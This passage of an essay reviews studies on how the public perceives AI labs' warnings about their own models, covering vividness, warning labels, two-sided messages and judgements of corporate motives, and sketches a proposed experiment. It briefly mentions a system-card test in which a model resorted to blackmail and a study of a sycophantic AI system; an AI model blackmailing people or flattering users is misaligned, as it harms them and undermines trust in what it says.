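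This is good evidence that the warnings do not distract individual readers, at least in the short term. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence does not show whether the warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It also does not show whether people believe the companies, because Hoes and Gilardi did not ask about sincerity or trust. In the second experiment, they asked participants how powerful they thought AI was, which comes close to measuring a warning's value as advertising, but they focus on harms in their article and do not report the answers.

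A single news report about a system card would probably have less effect than five alarming items in a row, unless the report is unusually vivid. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a study led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes or chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but stories about an individual victim raised it more than stories based on statistics. Anthropic's blackmail exercise is much more vivid than a table of refusal rates, so people who learn about a card from the news may remember its most dramatic test and never hear what the company concluded from it.

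Extinction may not be the best subject for a company that wants the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. Several of the researchers work for campaign groups, but Hoes and Gilardi also found that people worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Neither study tested investors, who may respond differently.

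### Safeguards that people take for granted

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) included a small experiment on safeguards in a survey of American adults and AI researchers. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. Some read nothing more, some read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely for the model, and some read that it had no such safeguards. Everyone then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

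| What people read about safeguards | Public: average rating | Public: in favour | AI researchers: average rating | AI researchers: in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 42% | 0.52 | 54% |
| The company has none | −0.70 | 21% | −0.60 | 22% |
| The company has them | 0.25 | 48% | 0.54 | 56% |

Each group in the table had between 168 and 260 people. Across both samples, support was about 1.03 points higher with safeguards than without them, but no higher than when people read nothing about safeguards. (The paper's methods section says that the public skipped the experiments, but its appendix gives the public's results.)

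People who read nothing about safeguards seem to have assumed that the company had some. If the public treats AI labs the same way, a lab gains little by announcing its safeguards and loses a lot by admitting that it lacks them, so such an admission would be good evidence of candour. The result also weakens the argument that a company's silence reveals its lack of safeguards, because that argument requires an audience that assumes the worst when a company says nothing.

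This scenario differs a lot from a system card. Its safeguards protected the model from suffering rather than people from the model, and people may react differently when their own safety is at stake. Participants also learned directly that safeguards were missing, whereas in real life a journalist would have to find that admission in a long document and think it worth reporting.

### Warnings that attract

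Critics who call the warnings marketing assume that danger is attractive. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that AI executives are using a radically new strategy when they claim their tools could wipe out civilisation, whereas the nuclear industry always minimised its risks. Psychologists have tested a milder version of this assumption with television.

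In experiments published in 1996, Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested whether warning labels put viewers off violent programmes or made them want to watch more. Students read descriptions of programmes with and without warnings, and the warnings increased their interest in the violent ones. Bushman repeated the test in 2006 with about 900 people aged nine and over. Warnings again made violent programmes more attractive, but labels that only described the content did not. In a Dutch experiment in 2009, 310 children and teenagers were similarly more interested in video games with labels for violence or a high minimum age.

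Research on other warnings is less consistent. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Victoria Bridgland and colleagues pooled studies of trigger warnings, which alert people to distressing material. They found that the warnings either had no effect on whether people looked at the material or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to look.

The usual explanation for the forbidden-fruit effect is that people resent attempts to limit their choices. This would apply to a restricted model only if people felt the company had taken away something they could otherwise have had. Most of the public had no plans to use Claude Mythos Preview, and a bank's head of security would want it for its usefulness even if it were unrestricted. The difference between the two types of label suggests that a headline calling a model too dangerous for the public is more likely to have this effect than a card that soberly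 lists its abilities.

A warning might also attract customers by showing what the model can do, but people do not always think more highly of a system when they see more of its abilities. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. Those who saw three functions recognised that the assistant could do more, but this had no reliable effect on how intelligent or trustworthy they thought it was. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. The result also may not apply to a warning that a model can find unknown flaws in every major web browser, which is far more impressive than having two extra functions.

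### Admissions that win trust

Parmy Olson cited research from the 1940s on speakers who admit the weaknesses of their case. That research has grown into a large literature on two-sided messages. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of about 100 comparisons found that messages that raised an objection and answered it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, messages that left the objection unanswered were slightly less persuasive. In advertisements, unanswered admissions made the advertiser more credible but did not make the advertisement more persuasive. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising also found that admissions made advertisers more credible.

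Some admissions help because they imply a strength. In 1992 Cornelia Pechmann studied advertisements that promoted an ice cream's taste but admitted it was high in calories. Consumers associate calories with a creamy taste, so the admission made the claim about taste more believable. An AI company that admits its model is dangerously good at hacking may benefit in the same way.

A delay before people receive a product can also change the effect of a warning. In experiments published in 2013, Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope added warnings about side effects to advertisements for products such as cigarettes and artificial sweeteners. The warnings put people off products they would receive soon, but when delivery was months away, the warnings led people to trust the advertisement more and buy more. If this holds for AI, a warning about a future model could help a company's reputation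 more than a warning about the one it sells today. But the effect depends on people remembering the company's frankness once they have stopped thinking about the danger, and many readers of a news report may remember only the danger.

Fortune (2026) suggests that Amodei's warnings reassured engineers, business customers and investors who would have trusted Anthropic's motives anyway, but may have led other people to associate the company with danger. The article draws on the experience of airlines and the linguist George Lakoff's argument that people cannot help picturing what someone tells them not to think about.

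One recent experiment found that admitting an AI system's flaw slightly reduced trust in it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a system that was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its users. A label that disclosed this lowered moral trust in the system by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. A drop of 0.18 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the label would trust the system less than one who didn't about 55% of the time. The labels had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice. The reported measures concern the system, so they don't show whether the labels raised trust in its developer.

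Laws such as California's SB 53 should reduce the credit a company gets for the admissions they require, if readers know about those laws.

### How people judge a company's motives

Marketing researchers have studied a similar problem with corporate good works, which may be sincere, commercially useful or both. In 2006 Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz reported three experiments on companies with bad reputations. Good works improved a company's image when people thought its motives were sincere, made no difference when the motives were unclear, and damaged its image when they seemed insincere. People were most suspicious when the cause was closely connected to the company's business, as when a tobacco company supports cancer research, and when they learned of the company's support from the company itself. A company could overcome this suspicion by spending more on the cause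 than on advertising its support.

By these standards, an AI lab that warns about its own model is at a disadvantage, because the cause is closely connected to its business and the news usually comes from the lab itself. The experiments suggest that the lab would be more convincing if someone else broke the news, or if it visibly gave up more than it gained in publicity. Such a sacrifice would help only if news reports mentioned it, because people cannot give OpenAI credit for expensive monitoring they have never heard of.

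Admitting self-interest may help too. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier found in 2003 that people were more sceptical of a company that obviously stood to benefit when it claimed to act only for the public good than when it acknowledged the benefit. Pam Ellen, Deborah Webb and Lois Mohr reported in 2006 that consumers usually saw mixed motives in companies' good works, and responded best when they thought a company was both acting on its values and pursuing a sound business strategy. A lab might therefore lose little trust by saying that it restricted a model both to prevent misuse and because it was short of chips.

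Promises can also backfire. In experiments published in 2009, Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz described to participants a company whose statements about social responsibility conflicted with its conduct. Participants thought the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the conduct than when it came after. This suggests that a lab that publishes a safety framework and then breaks it will look worse than one that explains its conduct only afterwards, but only to people who know what the framework said.

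These are individual studies, many with students as participants, so they are weaker evidence than the pooled results on two-sided messages. A newer experiment supports the idea that people prefer outside checks. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people in seven countries to evaluate hypothetical AI regulation proposals with varying features, and people generally preferred public governance to private self-regulation. However, they were judging rules, and may not apply the same preference when deciding whether to believe a specific claim by a company.

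### The missing experiment

A direct test could use a short news article about an invented lab that gives its new model only to selected organisations because, it says, the model is too good at hacking. Researchers would write two variants of each of three details, combine them into eight versions of the article, and give each participant one at random.

| Detail | One version | Other version | What a careful reader should conclude from the second version |
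|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the restriction | The company loses $5 million in sales | The company loses $2 billion in sales | The company is more likely to be sincere |
| Outside confirmation | Only the company has tested the model | A government institute has confirmed the result | The model is more likely to be dangerous |
| Commercial benefit | The company has no plans to raise money | The company will sell shares next month | The restriction is weaker evidence of sincerity |

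In the version where the restriction costs the company little, the researchers should not explain the low cost by saying that the company lacks chips, because a shortage would also give it another motive for the restriction. Two further groups would read about the same model on general sale, one with a warning and one without. Comparing these two groups would show what the warning adds to people's opinion of the model's abilities, and comparing them with the main groups would show what the restriction adds.

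Participants would separately rate how likely it is that the model could do serious harm, that the company's leaders believe it could, and that this belief led to the restriction. They could then rate both fear and profit highly as motives, which the Politico poll did not clearly allow. The researchers could measure expectations about future conduct by asking how likely the company would be to hold back its next model if a rival had already released a similar one.

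They could also ask about support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2023 survey, Americans who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. A survey cannot show which opinion causes the other, but this experiment could test whether a costly display of caution raises trust and reduces support for regulation.

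Participants might not notice the details. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used multiple-choice questions about the articles in its materials, including one on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Similar questions here would show whether people who ignored the $2 billion thought it unimportant or missed it.

If the effects are about as small as those of the sycophancy labels, say 0.1 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 3,100 people across its eight main groups for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of any one detail. Signalling theory also predicts that a sacrifice is less convincing when the company profits from the publicity. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between a sacrifice's effect with and without that profit, the researchers would need about 12,500 people, more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all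 three of their experiments.

Some participants could read an extract from an invented system card instead of the article, which would show how much of a card's effect remains when people learn about it from the news. A few weeks later, the researchers could tell all participants that the company had put the model on general sale after nine weeks, and ask again whether the company's fear had been sincere.
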